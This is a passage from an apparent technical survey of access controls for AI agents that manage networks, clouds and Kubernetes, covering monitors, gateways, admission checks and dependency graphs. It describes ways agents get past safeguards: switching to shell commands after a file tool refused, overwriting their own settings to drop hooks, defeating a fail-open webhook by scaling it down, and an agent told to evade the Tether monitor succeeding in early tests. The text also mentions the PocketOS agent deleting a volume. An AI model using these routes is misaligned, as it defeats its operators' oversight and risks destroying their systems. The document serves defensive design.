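The parameter layer restricts the parameters an agent can use in a request, which Bierman and Bjorklund's rules cannot do. Malik and colleagues call this layer critical. Without it, an agent allowed to look up devices could list the entire network. The system also refused more requests at this layer than at any other.

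The authors concede that text patterns cannot express every constraint. One sample policy denies any environment whose name matches `prod-.*`, which means "prod-" followed by anything. It would not block an environment called "production-7", because no hyphen follows the "prod". A pattern that lists what the agent may touch is safer, because it blocks any name that isn't listed. Another sample policy works this way and allows only three named data centres.

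Each tool's team writes the rules for that tool, in a file that colleagues review like any other code. After Microsoft switched to this arrangement from a central one in the fourth month, the median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. Speed matters for safety because people who wait a week for a narrow permission will be tempted to ask for a broad one. One acknowledged limitation is that the arrangement assumes every tool team knows enough about security to write good rules.

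Every agent request carries what Malik and colleagues call a compound identity, which combines a token from the person the agent is acting for, the agent's own identity, and the context, such as the incident that triggered the request. The system grants only the permissions common to all three. This is the same calculation as in the table of staging requests, applied to a live network. Because the person must have an active session, an agent responding to an incident at three in the morning may have no one whose authority it can act under.

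Even with a valid identity, an agent could not write to the core platform or to network devices reached through a proxy, and it could not connect to devices directly at all. To make a change there, it had to request a playbook, a workflow with fixed steps that engineers wrote, tested and approved before anyone could use it. Microsoft had more than 60 playbooks, which ran with write permissions that the agent did not have. Agents could use temporary permission for configuration changes, which lasted at most eight hours, only through playbooks. They could not start the process for production writes that needed approval from several people.

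An agent restricted to playbooks can't compose its own commands, but it still chooses which playbook to run, on what and when, so it can do damage by running a well-reviewed restart procedure on the wrong router. Each playbook also deliberately runs under its own identity, which lets the agent trigger changes it has no permission to make directly. The rules about who may start which playbook, and with which parameters, therefore matter as much as the ban on direct writes.

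### How much do zero unauthorised writes prove?

Malik and colleagues report that the system recorded no unauthorised writes in eight months and blocked all 47 attempts it detected to gain extra privileges. Each check took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and 8.1 milliseconds or less for 99% of requests, far less than the seconds a language model takes to produce a request. The system refused 0.3% of legitimate operations.

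If the figures are right, the speed and low rate of wrong refusals suggest that detailed rules need not slow agents down or obstruct them much. But all the figures come from the people who built the system, and no outsider has checked them.

Agents had no permission to write to the core platform or to devices, so any unauthorised write there would have meant that the monitor had failed or that an agent had found a way around it. It is useful to know that this did not happen in eight months, but it is not evidence that agents can safely hold write permissions on those systems, because they held none. The paper's access matrix does let agents write to telemetry and to corporate and development services, subject to each tool's rules, although another table lists agents as read-only. The paper gives no count of the writes that agents made or attempted, so the zero unauthorised writes cannot be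 compared with a total.

The count of 47 blocked attempts has a similar problem, because it would leave out any attempt the system failed to detect. The count of unauthorised writes would probably leave it out too. According to the paper, agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope because the model hallucinated abilities it did not have. That is a good reason to deny access by default, even if the totals are unreliable.

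The volume of activity is also unclear. The abstract describes agents and playbooks "processing thousands of operations daily", while the results table lists 450 agent operations a day. Playbook steps might account for the difference, but the paper reports only 1,474 playbook runs in its measurement period. If that period was the full eight months, there were about six runs a day, and each would have needed more than 200 operations to bring the daily total to 2,000. It is safer to use the lower figure of 450 a day. At that rate, the system handled roughly 108,000 agent operations in all and, if the 0.3% applies to all of them, wrongly refused one or two a day.

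"Unauthorised" does not cover a write that the rules permit but that turns out to be a mistake. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), a companion paper, gives some idea of how common such mistakes are. It describes agents that classify a network incident, plan a repair, carry it out and verify the result. The system builds its playbooks by observing how engineers resolve incidents and checking the extracted procedure against past cases. Malik reports that it resolves more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human help, in minutes where people took hours. In "less than 5%" of cases, it acted when no action was needed. Malik says none of these actions affected customers, but gives few raw numbers for any of these results. If the true rate were close to 5% and applied to the 1,474 playbook runs, some 70 of them would have been authorised but unnecessary.

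The compound identity requires a person with an active session, but in the companion paper agents can earn more autonomy through good results, up to a level at which no person is involved in approved categories of incident. The highest level lets an agent refine its own operating procedures. If those procedures include the playbooks, the agent can change the steps in them, even though playbooks were given write access because their steps were fixed and reviewed. Malik does not say whether any agent has reached that level.

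### Conditions about everything else

Rules in all of these languages allow or deny a request based on the information that comes with it: the requester, operation, resource, values and circumstances. "The agent may delete a disk only if nothing depends on it" is a condition about other resources. An administrator could approximate it by labelling unused disks and allowing the agent to delete only disks with that label. The rule is then only as reliable as the person or system updating the labels, since a disk labelled unused last week may be in use today.

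Access rules can fail to prevent side effects even inside the configuration they protect. Some data models have settings that exclude each other. For example, a network interface might have either a fixed address or one it obtains automatically, and creating the automatic setting removes the fixed address. Under RFC 8341, a user who may create the automatic setting needs no permission to delete the fixed one, because the deletion is a side effect of a permitted change. An agent with no right to delete anything could therefore still take a machine off its known address. RFC 8341 warns administrators about this in its notes on security.

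Access rules can also allow requests that are harmless individually but harmful together. An agent that may restart any web server can restart them all within a minute, because each request is allowed on its own. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and name limits on combined effects as one of the two main unsolved problems. Microsoft's cap of ten devices helps, but those ten could include a router and its only backup.

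Malik's system assesses the risk of a repair separately from the access rules. Before the repair, it works out which services and customers would suffer if the repair failed, whether there is enough spare capacity to do without the device being repaired for a while, and whether other work in progress would make matters worse. If the possible damage exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the repair and calls an engineer.

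Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that an access-control system can keep an agent within its permissions but "cannot ensure that the correct action is performed". For example, a rule might allow the repair agent to delete disks in staging. Deleting an unused disk there would save money, but the rule would still allow the deletion after a developer moved the only copy of a test database onto that disk.

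## Where must requests be checked so that no change goes unchecked?

A rule restricts only the requests that reach the program applying it. For example, Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions covered only its web dashboard, so it did not stop the PocketOS agent, which used the API.

In 1972 James P. Anderson wrote a planning study on computer security for the US Air Force, which set out what makes such a check reliable. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, restate his three conditions for a reference monitor:

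- It is always invoked, so no access happens without it.
- It is tamper-proof, so the programs it restricts cannot change it.
- It is verifiable, meaning small and simple enough for someone to show that it is correct.

Li and colleagues graded eleven defences for AI agents against these conditions. Rules in the prompt failed all three. They graded all seven defences outside the model as always invoked and tamper-proof, but most as only partly verifiable. Their audit did not cover provider interfaces or devices, where the same conditions apply.

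| Where the check stands | Always invoked? | Tamper-proof? | Verifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | No, the model may ignore them | No, other text can override them | No |
| Hook in the agent's software | Only for the tools it covers | Only if the agent cannot edit its settings | Partly |
| Gateway in front of the tools | Only if the agent has no other route | Yes, if it runs outside the agent's reach | Partly |
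| Provider interface | Yes, for operations that manage resources | Yes, unless the agent may edit the access rules | Customers can check their rules but not the provider's software |
| Device | Yes, for changes to its own settings | Yes, unless the agent has administrator access | Yes, for simple limits |

### Checks inside the agent's software

An instruction such as "never touch production" reaches the model in the same input as the logs, tickets and web pages it reads. The model might not follow the instruction, and text planted in a log might override it. Nobody can establish in advance what the model will do, because nobody can fully inspect the behaviour of its neural network.

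A hook is a small program that the agent's software runs before a tool call and that can stop the call. The audit grades hooks as always invoked and tamper-proof, which is right for the calls they cover. But Li and colleagues also tested three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found that checks on one tool often did not apply to another. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the working folder, but a shell command could write the same file. In all five runs where a real model chose the steps, it ended up using the shell, four times after the file tool had refused. Five runs are few, but nobody was attacking the agent, and the model was only trying to finish its task.

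In the mode that skips permission checks, all three agents could also overwrite their own settings files. The researchers did not test whether the software then adopts the new settings. If it does, an agent whose settings file lists the hooks could remove the hook that restricts it.

Claude Code and Codex CLI can also use a second model to judge proposed actions. When the researchers made that model's replies fail in five ways, both products blocked the action every time, though only after one to three minutes of retries. However, the judging model reads text that the agent wrote, which in Codex CLI includes the agent's justification. The researchers did not test how easily an agent could write text that wins approval for a harmful action.

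Even a hook that works perfectly checks only the requests made through the software that runs it. A colleague's script, or a second agent built on different software, can change the same firewall without triggering the hook.

### A gateway in front of the tools

A gateway is a separate program that stands between agents and their tools. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes one for agents that manage Kubernetes, the open-source system that runs programs across a cluster of machines. It is designed on the assumption that an attacker already controls the agent completely, so none of its guarantees depends on how the model behaves.

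For each tool call, the gateway sends the agent's identity, the user's identity, the tool, the arguments and session details to a policy program. The arguments matter because the same tool can increase a service from two copies to five or reduce it to none. The paper's sample policy lets an agent read information in its own namespaces, which are named partitions of a cluster, and propose changes to approved code repositories, where a colleague reviews them. The policy requires a person's approval for restarts and rescaling in production, and it refuses any request to scale a service to zero. An approval covers one exact combination of tool and arguments and then expires, so the agent cannot reuse it for a different change.

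Even a policy this short is easy to get wrong. According to a table elsewhere in the paper, agents may make most changes in development environments automatically, but the sample policy refuses such changes because it has no rule for them. Podala Narasimha describes the samples as illustrative. This omission errs on the safe side, but one that allowed too much would be just as easy to overlook.

The gateway works only if the agent cannot go around it. In this design, network rules let the agent connect only to the gateway, the DNS service, and the model's address. Separate tool servers behind the gateway hold the cluster's credentials. An agent that found a stray token, as one did at PocketOS, could not connect directly to the provider that accepts it.

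Podala Narasimha repeats the most important rules at the cluster's own interface, in case an agent gets past the gateway with a stolen token. The gateway can refuse a request earlier and with more information about it, but the interface is harder to bypass. The paper is a design study that works through four imagined incidents and reports no measurements, so it is unknown how many attacks the layers would stop or how much useful work they would block.

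### How Kubernetes handles a request

Every ordinary change to a Kubernetes cluster goes through a program called the API server, whether it comes from an engineer's command, a tool server or the cluster's own automation. Suppose the company on the example network runs three copies of its web server on Kubernetes, and a confused agent asks to set the number to zero. The API server handles the request in this order:

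1. Authentication. The server uses a token or certificate to establish which account sent the request. If the credentials are invalid, it rejects the request.
2. Authorization. It checks whether that account may perform this operation on this kind of resource in this namespace. The agent's account may change the number of copies, so the request passes. These rules usually take no account of the number requested.
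3. Mutating admission. Other checks may alter the request, for example by adding a label or filling in a missing memory limit.
4. Validating admission. Further checks read the altered request and accept or reject it, but cannot change it. A rule that forbids agents to set the number to zero would stop the request here.
5. Storage. If nothing has rejected the request, the server writes the result to the cluster's database. Other programs notice the new record and start or stop copies of the web server to match it.

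Validation comes after mutation so that nothing can alter a request once it has passed the final checks. A person who approves a request at a gateway sees it before any alterations, so it may still change after they approve it.

Requests that only read information skip both admission steps, so an administrator has to rely on authorization to keep passwords and tokens from an agent. Podala Narasimha gives the agent's role no access to either.

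The paper also includes a sample validating admission rule. It stops agents from deleting two common kinds of workload, scaling them to zero or changing them in namespaces that run the cluster itself. The API server enforces the rule on every request that matches it. A request to delete a disk, for example, does not match, so authorization would have to block it.

The rule also identifies agents by looking for accounts in a namespace called "agents". In the paper's full design, however, agents never contact the API server. The tool servers contact it for them, from a different namespace and under their own accounts, so the rule as printed would not apply to those requests. The paper notes in its list of components that the rules should also match the tool servers' accounts, but an administrator who copies only the sample could miss this.

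A similar gap exists when an agent proposes a change in a code repository. After a colleague accepts the proposal, a deployment program applies it under its own account, so a rule that names only agents doesn't cover the change. If the proposal sets the number of web servers to zero, the change will go through unless the colleague notices or another rule covers the deployment program.

### When the check itself is unavailable

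Some admission rules run inside the API server. Others run in webhooks, which are separate services that the API server contacts over the network. A webhook may crash or respond too slowly, so an administrator chooses in advance what the API server does in that case. With the setting "Ignore", the server continues as if the check had passed (failing open). With "Fail", it rejects the request (failing closed).

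A check that fails open lets requests through unchecked when the checking service is unavailable. This is likely to happen during an incident, when services are failing and repair agents are busy. An agent might even cause the outage if the checking service runs in the same cluster and the agent is allowed to rescale it. The agent could reduce the service to zero copies and then make the change that the service would have refused.

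Failing closed prevents this, but it can also block the repair. Suppose a webhook must approve every new copy of a program, and all copies of the webhook itself have crashed. The cluster cannot start replacements because no copy is running to approve them. Administrators can avoid this deadlock by exempting the webhook's namespace, but they then need another way to keep agents out of that namespace.

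When the check can't run, it is usually better to reject agents' requests (fail closed) than to let them through unchecked. The administrator can apply the check only to agents' accounts, so that engineers can keep working while agents are blocked from making changes until the check recovers. Podala Narasimha's sample rule fails closed and runs inside the API server, so it does not depend on a separate service.

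### The layer that people, scripts and agents share

Laboratories face this problem too, and a wrong command there can damage expensive equipment. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on their experience with agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. Agents there can move motors, run scans and measure the particle beam on instruments that scientists also control by hand and with scripts.

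They advise enforcing physical limits in the equipment's firmware or control software wherever possible, and otherwise in fixed tool code. A prompt can explain the limits but should not be relied on to enforce them. They also recommend a dedicated gateway for agents in EPICS, the software that controls much of the facility's equipment. The gateway exposes a chosen list of readings and settings, which agents can only read unless a particular workflow needs to write. Because the gateway sits between the agent's computer and the control system, the restriction applies to any agent, tool or script running on that computer, and changing the agent's code cannot remove it.

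They give the same advice for locks, which stop two users from operating an instrument at once. A lock belongs at the shared point closest to the equipment, where commands from agents, graphical programs, notebooks and scripts all pass. The tool server BAIT MCP has its check further from the equipment. It sends agents' commands to a queue that handles one operation at a time and blocks agents from moving a motor during a scan. But the queue does not detect an operator moving the motor through another program. Du and colleagues state that the arrangement assumes nobody bypasses the queue.

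BAIT MCP also leaves human approval to the agent's software. This avoids several approval steps that behave differently, but an agent whose software has no approval step can move equipment without review, even when every layer works as designed.

Du and colleagues extend these recommendations to networks and Linux servers. They recommend that the service making a change enforce permissions and, just before acting, check again that any approval still applies. A script or a second agent should not be able to bypass the approval by reaching the same resource another way. The paper does not report a facility-wide trial of these proposals.

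In a cloud account, the shared layer is usually the provider's interface. A check on a virtual machine itself would be too narrow, because the machine's own settings cannot stop someone from deleting it through the provider. But a check at the shared layer affects everyone who uses it. Railway's new 48-hour delay, for example, applies to engineers as well as agents.

### What a check near the device cannot see

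A check closer to the device catches requests from more routes but has less information about each one. On the example network, an agent's software may have the whole conversation in which an engineer asked it to cut staging off from the database. A gateway may have a record of the engineer, the agent and the incident. The firewall receives only an account name and a request to delete rule 2. It would receive the same request if the agent had misread a log and nobody wanted staging cut off.

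Some designs send more of this information with the request. Podala Narasimha's gateway exchanges the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, and the tool servers then allow only actions that both are permitted to take. The new token identifies who is making the request but doesn't give the reason for it. Microsoft's network agents also attach the incident that triggered the request, though an open incident does not prove that a particular change will help resolve it.

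*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system for supercomputers that many research groups share. AEGIS turns the purpose of a task into limits that a machine can check. Each agent receives a profile listing the folders, network addresses, tools and amounts of data its task needs. The user can write the profile, choose a template or have a language model derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in the scheduler. A monitor on each machine records the agent's calls to the operating system, and a central service compares them with the profile.

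In the researchers' own tests, which covered only four classes of attack, these limits alone detected 75% of attacks, and adding patterns from known attacks raised the figure to 100%. AEGIS also collects evidence at intervals (one second in the main test) before it slows, suspends or stops the job, so the forbidden action may already have happened. That can limit the slow theft of a large dataset, but it is too late to stop a single request from deleting a disk. If a language model derives the profile, it may also misread the task, and the signature would then protect the wrong limits.

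### Tether, a monitor with proofs

An agent that writes its own programs is hard to monitor, because the text of a script does not reveal everything the script will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google and Google DeepMind, describes a monitor that first runs the script in a disposable copy of the file system. The monitor records the script's system calls and holds its outgoing network requests. From these records it works out simpler actions, such as "copy" or "upload", and checks them against a policy. If the policy allows them, the monitor applies the file changes and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

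Tether also tracks where sensitive data has gone. Suppose an agent may upload a public report but not a company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into it and tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows only the first, because copying the inventory also copied its "sensitive" label to the report.

The researchers wrote the policy language in Lean 4, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They proved that adding a permissive rule cannot cancel a denial, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that a denied action leaves Tether's record of the system unchanged. They also proved seven guarantees about the 24-rule policy in their tests, including that an agent that starts without data labelled secret never receives any.

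These proofs begin with the list of simple actions and do not cover the step that derives it from system calls. If that step misses a copy, the policy may allow a forbidden upload. The researchers tested the step with randomly generated workflows and with an agent instructed to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version and in none against the third, after the researchers fixed gaps such as missed hard links, which give one file a second name. The proofs also assume that the operating system, the tracing software and the network proxy work correctly.

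On recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs it could model and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Claude Code's model-based monitor, with its default rules, caught 91.6% of the same harmful runs and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. When the researchers gave the monitor Tether's policy in writing, it blocked fewer harmless runs but missed more harmful ones.

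Sistla and colleagues produced these figures themselves, and the perfect score depends on which runs they counted. They left out runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block but not yet follow in detail, and attacks that depend on meaning, such as a malicious edit to a file the agent is allowed to edit. They also refined the policy on benchmark runs, so it may block more harmless work in other settings.

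Tether is of limited use for shared infrastructure because it watches the machine the agent runs on. Its eleven actions include deleting a file but not deleting a cloud disk. The `volumeDelete` request at PocketOS would have appeared as data sent to Railway's address, much like a request to list the disks. The policy could block the address, but then the agent could not use Railway at all. Tether would need to read the requests to tell them apart, and it currently decrypts secure web traffic only for the benchmarks' imitation services. Running a command in a copy of the file system also cannot show what a deletion would do at the provider.

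### Counting an agent's earlier requests

Like access rules, Kubernetes admission normally checks each request on its own. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) applies admission control to agents' actions in general and adds a history of each agent's requests. An agent must prove its identity and present a signed token for the operation. The protocol then calculates a risk score from the operation, the resource and the agent's recent requests. It approves requests with low scores, sends those with middling scores to a person and refuses those with high scores. Three refusals within ten minutes trigger a cooldown, during which the agent can do nothing.

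An approved request receives a single-use execution token. The system making the change has to require this token, because otherwise the agent could skip the protocol and call the provider directly.

In Fernandez's main test, one agent made 500 requests for financial transfers, each with a risk score low enough for automatic approval. With its history switched off, the program approved all 500. With the history on, it approved two, sent the next eight to a person, refused three and blocked the other 487 during the cooldown. Since only the history differed, this result follows almost directly from the design. A legitimate job that had to repeat the same operation 500 times would have been refused in the same way.

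Calculating a score takes less than a microsecond, but looking up the history takes longer. In one of Fernandez's tests, the protocol handled about 376,000 requests a second with the history in the program's own memory, and about 4,200 with the faster of two designs that used a separate database. Either rate would be ample for Microsoft's network agents.

Deciding which requests to count together is harder. An earlier scoring scheme counted all of an agent's requests together, so many harmless requests in one place could cause an unrelated and more important one to be refused. The newer scheme counts separately for each combination of agent, operation and resource, so each agent gets its own allowance. In Fernandez's test with several agents on one shared resource, each received two automatic approvals, so fifty agents could make a hundred changes.

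Counting each resource separately also fails to stop an agent from restarting every web server once. Each server's count stays at one, so if the protocol approves the first restart automatically, it will probably approve the rest. The score doesn't reflect that the servers do the same job and that the website needs at least one of them running.

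## How can a request be checked against what depends on the resource?

To block a server restart that would take a website down, a check needs a record of what relies on each server. A dependency graph can serve as this record. Its nodes are resources and services, and an arrow runs from each node to every other node it depends on. Li, Liu and colleagues keep such a graph of a cloud account, and each node in it also stores the provider's identifier for the resource, its owner, its current state, and a history of who changed it and why.

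The example network has several kinds of arrow.

| Kind | Example | If the target disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Database machine → database subnet | The machine has no network |
| Attachment | Database machine → its disk | The machine loses everything stored there |
| Reference | Firewall rule 1 → web subnet | The rule admits addresses that nobody uses |
| Routing | Web subnet → route to the database subnet | Traffic between them has no path |

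Arrows also go from the web servers to the database and rule 1, and from the database to its machine and disk.

### The procedure for a deletion

Suppose an agent asks to delete a resource, and the access rules allow it to delete resources of that kind. The dependency check then looks for everything else that the deletion would affect:

1. Find the resource in the graph. If it isn't there, the check cannot give an answer, and a person has to decide.
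2. Follow the arrows backwards. Collect every node with an arrow to the resource, then every node with an arrow to one of those, until no new ones turn up.
3. Compare the collected nodes with the ones this agent may affect.
4. Allow the deletion if the agent may affect all of them. Refuse it if any of them is on a list of things the agent must never affect. Otherwise escalate, which means sending the request and the list of nodes to a person.

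Let D(r) be the set of nodes with a path of arrows to the resource r. Let A be the set of nodes the agent may affect and N the set it must never affect, where A and N do not overlap. The check allows the deletion if D(r) ⊆ A, refuses it if D(r) contains any member of N, and escalates otherwise. If nothing depends on r, D(r) is empty and the check allows the deletion. The search follows each arrow at most once, so it stays fast even on a large graph.

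The direction matters because following the arrows forwards from the database would list what the database needs, such as its disk, and miss the web servers that need the database.

Now suppose an engineer asks the agent to replace the database's disk during a maintenance window on Saturday night. Everyone has accepted that the database and the website will be down for an hour, so the agent may affect the database machine, the database and the web servers. Nobody has mentioned the backups, which are on the same disk. The outcome depends on whether the graph has an arrow from the backups to the disk.

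| | Backups recorded | Backups not recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the disk directly | Database machine, database, backups | Database machine, database |
| Depends on it through the database | Web servers | Web servers |
| Outside what the agent may affect | Backups | Nothing |
| Decision | Escalate | Allow |

Without that arrow, the agent deletes the disk and then has no backup to restore to the new one. On an ordinary weekday, when the agent may not affect the database, the check would stop the deletion with either version of the graph. But the person who received the incomplete list would see only a database and some web servers, and might approve the request, thinking the backups were safe. PocketOS also kept its backups on the volume its agent deleted.

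The procedure is too strict when several resources do the same job, because it treats every dependency as essential. The website has an arrow to each of its three web servers, so deleting any one of them appears to affect the website, although the other two would be enough. A check needs a minimum count, such as "at least two of these three", to allow one deletion and refuse a second.

### Scoring the damage

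A restart or a resize may only slow other services down, so a yes-or-no list of what it affects is too crude. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes GuardedAct, a system that gives each proposed repair a score for its "blast radius", the amount of harm it could do to other services:

B(a) = Σ w(s) · p(s | a)

The sum covers every service s within a set number of steps of the target in the service graph. The weight w(s) is the service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1. To estimate p(s | a), GuardedAct replays traffic in a sandbox with the repair applied. It counts a service as degraded whenever its slowest 1% of requests take over 50% longer than before, or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. The estimate is the fraction of the simulated period during which the service is degraded.

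For example, suppose a simulated restart of the database lasts 20 minutes. The web servers have a weight of 0.9 and are degraded for two minutes, which adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A reporting service has a weight of 0.2 but takes ten minutes to reconnect, which adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The total is 0.19, and more than half of it comes from the reporting service.

The weights make the score a poor guide to deletions. Backups receive almost no requests, so their weight is close to zero and losing them all would barely change the score. A score like this suits restarts and capacity changes, where the main risk is to live traffic.

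Measures based only on distance in the graph give the same value to reading a resource and deleting it, because both happen at the same node. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) uses such a measure and acknowledges this limitation, though its other checks can still flag the deletion.

### AWS's refusal to delete a firewall in use

Providers already check some dependencies themselves. On AWS, a security group is a set of firewall rules that applies to the machines attached to it. According to AWS's *DeleteSecurityGroup*, a request to delete one fails with the error `DependencyViolation` if the group is attached to a machine or network interface, is referred to by another group in the same private network, or is associated with another private network. This check is a simpler version of the deletion procedure that covers only direct dependencies and allows no exceptions for any requester.

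The refusal is useful against an agent because the provider's interface enforces it, whatever the agent's reasoning. But an agent that also has permission to change which groups a machine uses can detach the group and then delete it, and each request would succeed. Tools such as Terraform delete dependents first, so a complete teardown may never trigger the error. The refusal therefore mainly protects against deleting a group without knowing that something depends on it.

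AWS's check also protects only the security group as a whole, not the individual rules in it. If the three firewall rules of the example network were in a security group, AWS would refuse to delete the group while the database was using it. But an agent with permission to edit the group could still remove the rule that admits the web servers, because AWS doesn't count individual rules as in use.

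The check also misses some references from other networks. Two private networks can be "peered", or joined, even when they belong to different customers, and a rule in one can then refer to a security group in the other. AWS's *Update your security groups to reference peer security groups* explains that the owner of the second network can still delete that group. The rule then becomes "stale" and stays in place until somebody removes it by hand. A rule can also become stale when someone deletes a transit gateway, a hub that connects networks, according to AWS's *describe-stale-security-groups*.

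An agent or a gateway can look for these references beforehand. One AWS command lists the peered networks whose rules refer to a group, and AWS's *Why can't I delete a security group* gives another that lists the network interfaces attached to it. Both are needed, since a group with no interfaces attached may still appear in another group's rules. The deletion request has a dry-run option, but AWS describes it as a test of the caller's permissions, so a successful dry run does not show that the group is unused.

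### Kubernetes quotas and disruption budgets

When several teams share a Kubernetes cluster, each depends on the others leaving enough capacity. A resource quota limits what one namespace can use in total, such as ten pods (a pod is usually one running copy of a program) or 20 gigabytes of memory. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas*, the cluster rejects any request that would exceed the limit and returns an error message identifying the limit.

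The rejection does not always reach the agent. Engineers usually create a Deployment, an object that specifies how many copies should run, and other software creates the pods. If an agent submits a Deployment for thirty copies in a namespace with a quota of ten pods, the request succeeds but twenty of the pods never appear. An agent that relies on the successful reply will wrongly report that the job is finished, so it has to check the Deployment's status afterwards.

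A quota also has no effect on resources that already exist. It sets a maximum but no minimum, so removing every copy of the web server never exceeds the quota. It doesn't guarantee capacity either, because the quotas of all the namespaces can add up to more than the cluster has. In that case, capacity goes to whoever requests it first.

Kubernetes' *Disruptions* describes a disruption budget, in which the team that runs an application states how many copies must stay available. Anyone who wants to remove a pod (one running copy), say to empty a machine before repairing it, is supposed to request an eviction, and the cluster compares the request with the budget.

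Suppose the company's three web server copies run on three machines and the budget requires two. An agent that wants to repair all three machines asks to evict the first copy. The cluster allows it, and a replacement starts on another machine. If the agent asks to evict the second copy before the replacement is ready, the cluster refuses because only one copy would be left. Kubernetes' *API-initiated Eviction* gives the code for this refusal as 429, "Too Many Requests", and the agent can try again once the replacement is running. The simple deletion procedure lacked this count, which would have stopped an agent from taking down every web server in turn.

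The budget applies only to evictions, so deleting a pod directly or deleting the whole Deployment bypasses it. In March 2019, a user asked in the discussion *Users should be able to delete in a way that respects PodDisruptionBudgets* whether the delete command should get an option to respect the budget. A May 2025 version of the documentation still warns about the bypass. For agents, administrators can close most of the gap with access rules that let the agent's account request evictions but not delete pods or Deployments.

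Budgets can also block useful work. If the cluster has no room for a replacement copy, the eviction stays blocked until someone adds a machine. By default, an application whose copies are already failing can also block eviction, because the cluster waits for them to become healthy first. A repair agent is likely to run into this problem, and Kubernetes recommends a setting that allows unhealthy copies to be evicted.

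A budget counts the copies of an application but doesn't track what each one is doing. Kubernetes' *KEP-4563*, a proposal for a richer way to request evictions, describes budgets as the only standard protection application owners have against eviction, and as sufficient in basic cases. They are not enough for an application that must hand over its work before it stops.

### Statesman: checking a proposed network before building it

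Microsoft had to solve a version of this problem before language models could operate networks. *A Network-State Management Service* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2014) describes Microsoft's solution, Statesman, which ran in ten Azure data centres. Several automated programs managed the same switches there, including one that upgraded firmware and another that shut down faulty links. Each worked properly alone, but if one switched off a device for an upgrade while the other switched off its only backup, whole racks of servers would lose their connection.

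Under Statesman, these programs propose changes instead of sending commands to the network. Each program reads the *observed state*, a regularly updated record of the network's condition, and writes a *proposed state*, which lists the values to change. A checker merges acceptable proposals into the *target state*, and a separate updater sends the commands that make the network match it. Sun and colleagues compare this to version control, where programmers copy shared code, propose edits and merge them.

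The checker relies on a model of which settings depend on which. A switch needs power before it can run firmware, working firmware before anyone can configure it, and a configuration before its links and routes can work. A path across the network needs all the switches along it. For each setting, Statesman computes a yes-or-no value called "controllability", which shows whether the setting can currently be changed. The upgrade program reads this value for a switch's firmware, so its developers do not have to understand power supplies.

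For each proposal, the checker first drops any values that nobody can currently change, for example because the switch has lost power since the program last looked. It then resolves conflicts with proposals it has already accepted. Finally it builds a model of the network as it would be after the change and tests two invariants on it:

- Every rack's switch can reach every other rack in the data centre, and the outside world.
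- At least 99% of pairs of racks keep at least half of their normal capacity.

If either invariant fails, the checker rejects the proposal and records the reason as a code that the program can read.

Sun and colleagues demonstrated this on a section of a live data centre with ten blocks of racks, using two programs that contained no code about each other. Each block had four aggregation switches, which connect its racks to the rest of the network. The upgrade program kept proposing more switches to take down until the checker refused. In a healthy block it could take down two of the four, leaving each rack exactly half its capacity. Then the other program shut down a faulty link between one rack and switch 1 in the fourth block, which cut that rack to 75% of its capacity. When the upgrade reached that block, the checker accepted switches 1 and 2 together, because the rack had already lost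 its link to switch 1, and after that accepted only one switch at a time.

These invariants test whether the network would still work after a change, which following arrows cannot show. The checker can therefore allow the removal of a spare part and reject the removal of the last one. For the example network, the invariant would be "the web servers can reach the database". The checker would delete rule 1 in its model, find that the web servers' traffic now fell through to rule 3, and reject the change.

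### What carries over to agents

Statesman's invariants apply to every proposal, regardless of which program made it or why. Sun and colleagues intended them partly to protect against bugs in the management programs, and they would protect equally well against an agent's wrong diagnosis. Statesman's coded reasons for rejecting a proposal would also help an agent. Li, Liu and colleagues complain that a provider's error is "late feedback" that leaves the caller to guess whether the cause was old information, a hidden dependency or a used-up quota.

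The checking was fast enough for most maintenance. A round took 0.5 to 7.6 seconds in most of the data centres, and 99% of rounds in the most complex one finished within 11.2 seconds. In a test that shut down a faulty link, the checker took 0.28% of the total time and the commands to the switch took 57.7%. These are the builders' own measurements, from 2014.

Other parts of Statesman's design fit agents less well. Its programs could only propose new values for a fixed list of settings, so the checker could always compute what a proposal would do. If an agent submits a shell script instead, the checker has no proposed values to merge. To use such a checker, the agent would have to work through typed actions, which are operations chosen from a fixed list, with named parameters that have limited ranges.

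Statesman also accepted parts of proposals. If three of ten requested values could not change, it applied the other seven. Sun and colleagues had seen no harm from this, but their programs ran in a loop and were built to handle partial acceptance. If an agent planned several changes as a unit, such as building a new route and then removing the old one, it could end up with only the removal. Sun and colleagues planned to let programs mark groups of values that must succeed or fail together, and agents would need that feature from the start.

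The target state also persists after the program has gone on to other work. Engineers once took an upgraded switch out of service, reset it by hand to its factory firmware and put it back. Statesman detected the difference and upgraded the switch again without a new request. That was the right result, but if an agent's accepted proposal was a mistake, the updater would undo an engineer's manual correction in the same way, so the engineer has to change the target state as well as the switch.

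The two invariants cover far less than "nothing important breaks". They apply to the network's physical layout and deliberately exclude how the switches route traffic, because engineers sometimes cut one group of servers off from another on purpose. An agent could therefore misroute every packet in the data centre and still satisfy both. The upgrade program kept proposing changes until the checker refused, which is riskier when an agent does it, because the agent could keep trying different operations until it found a harmful one that no invariant covered. Bilal and colleagues also point out that a network verifier can justify putting a check in front of agents, but doesn't show that any agent has worked with it successfully.

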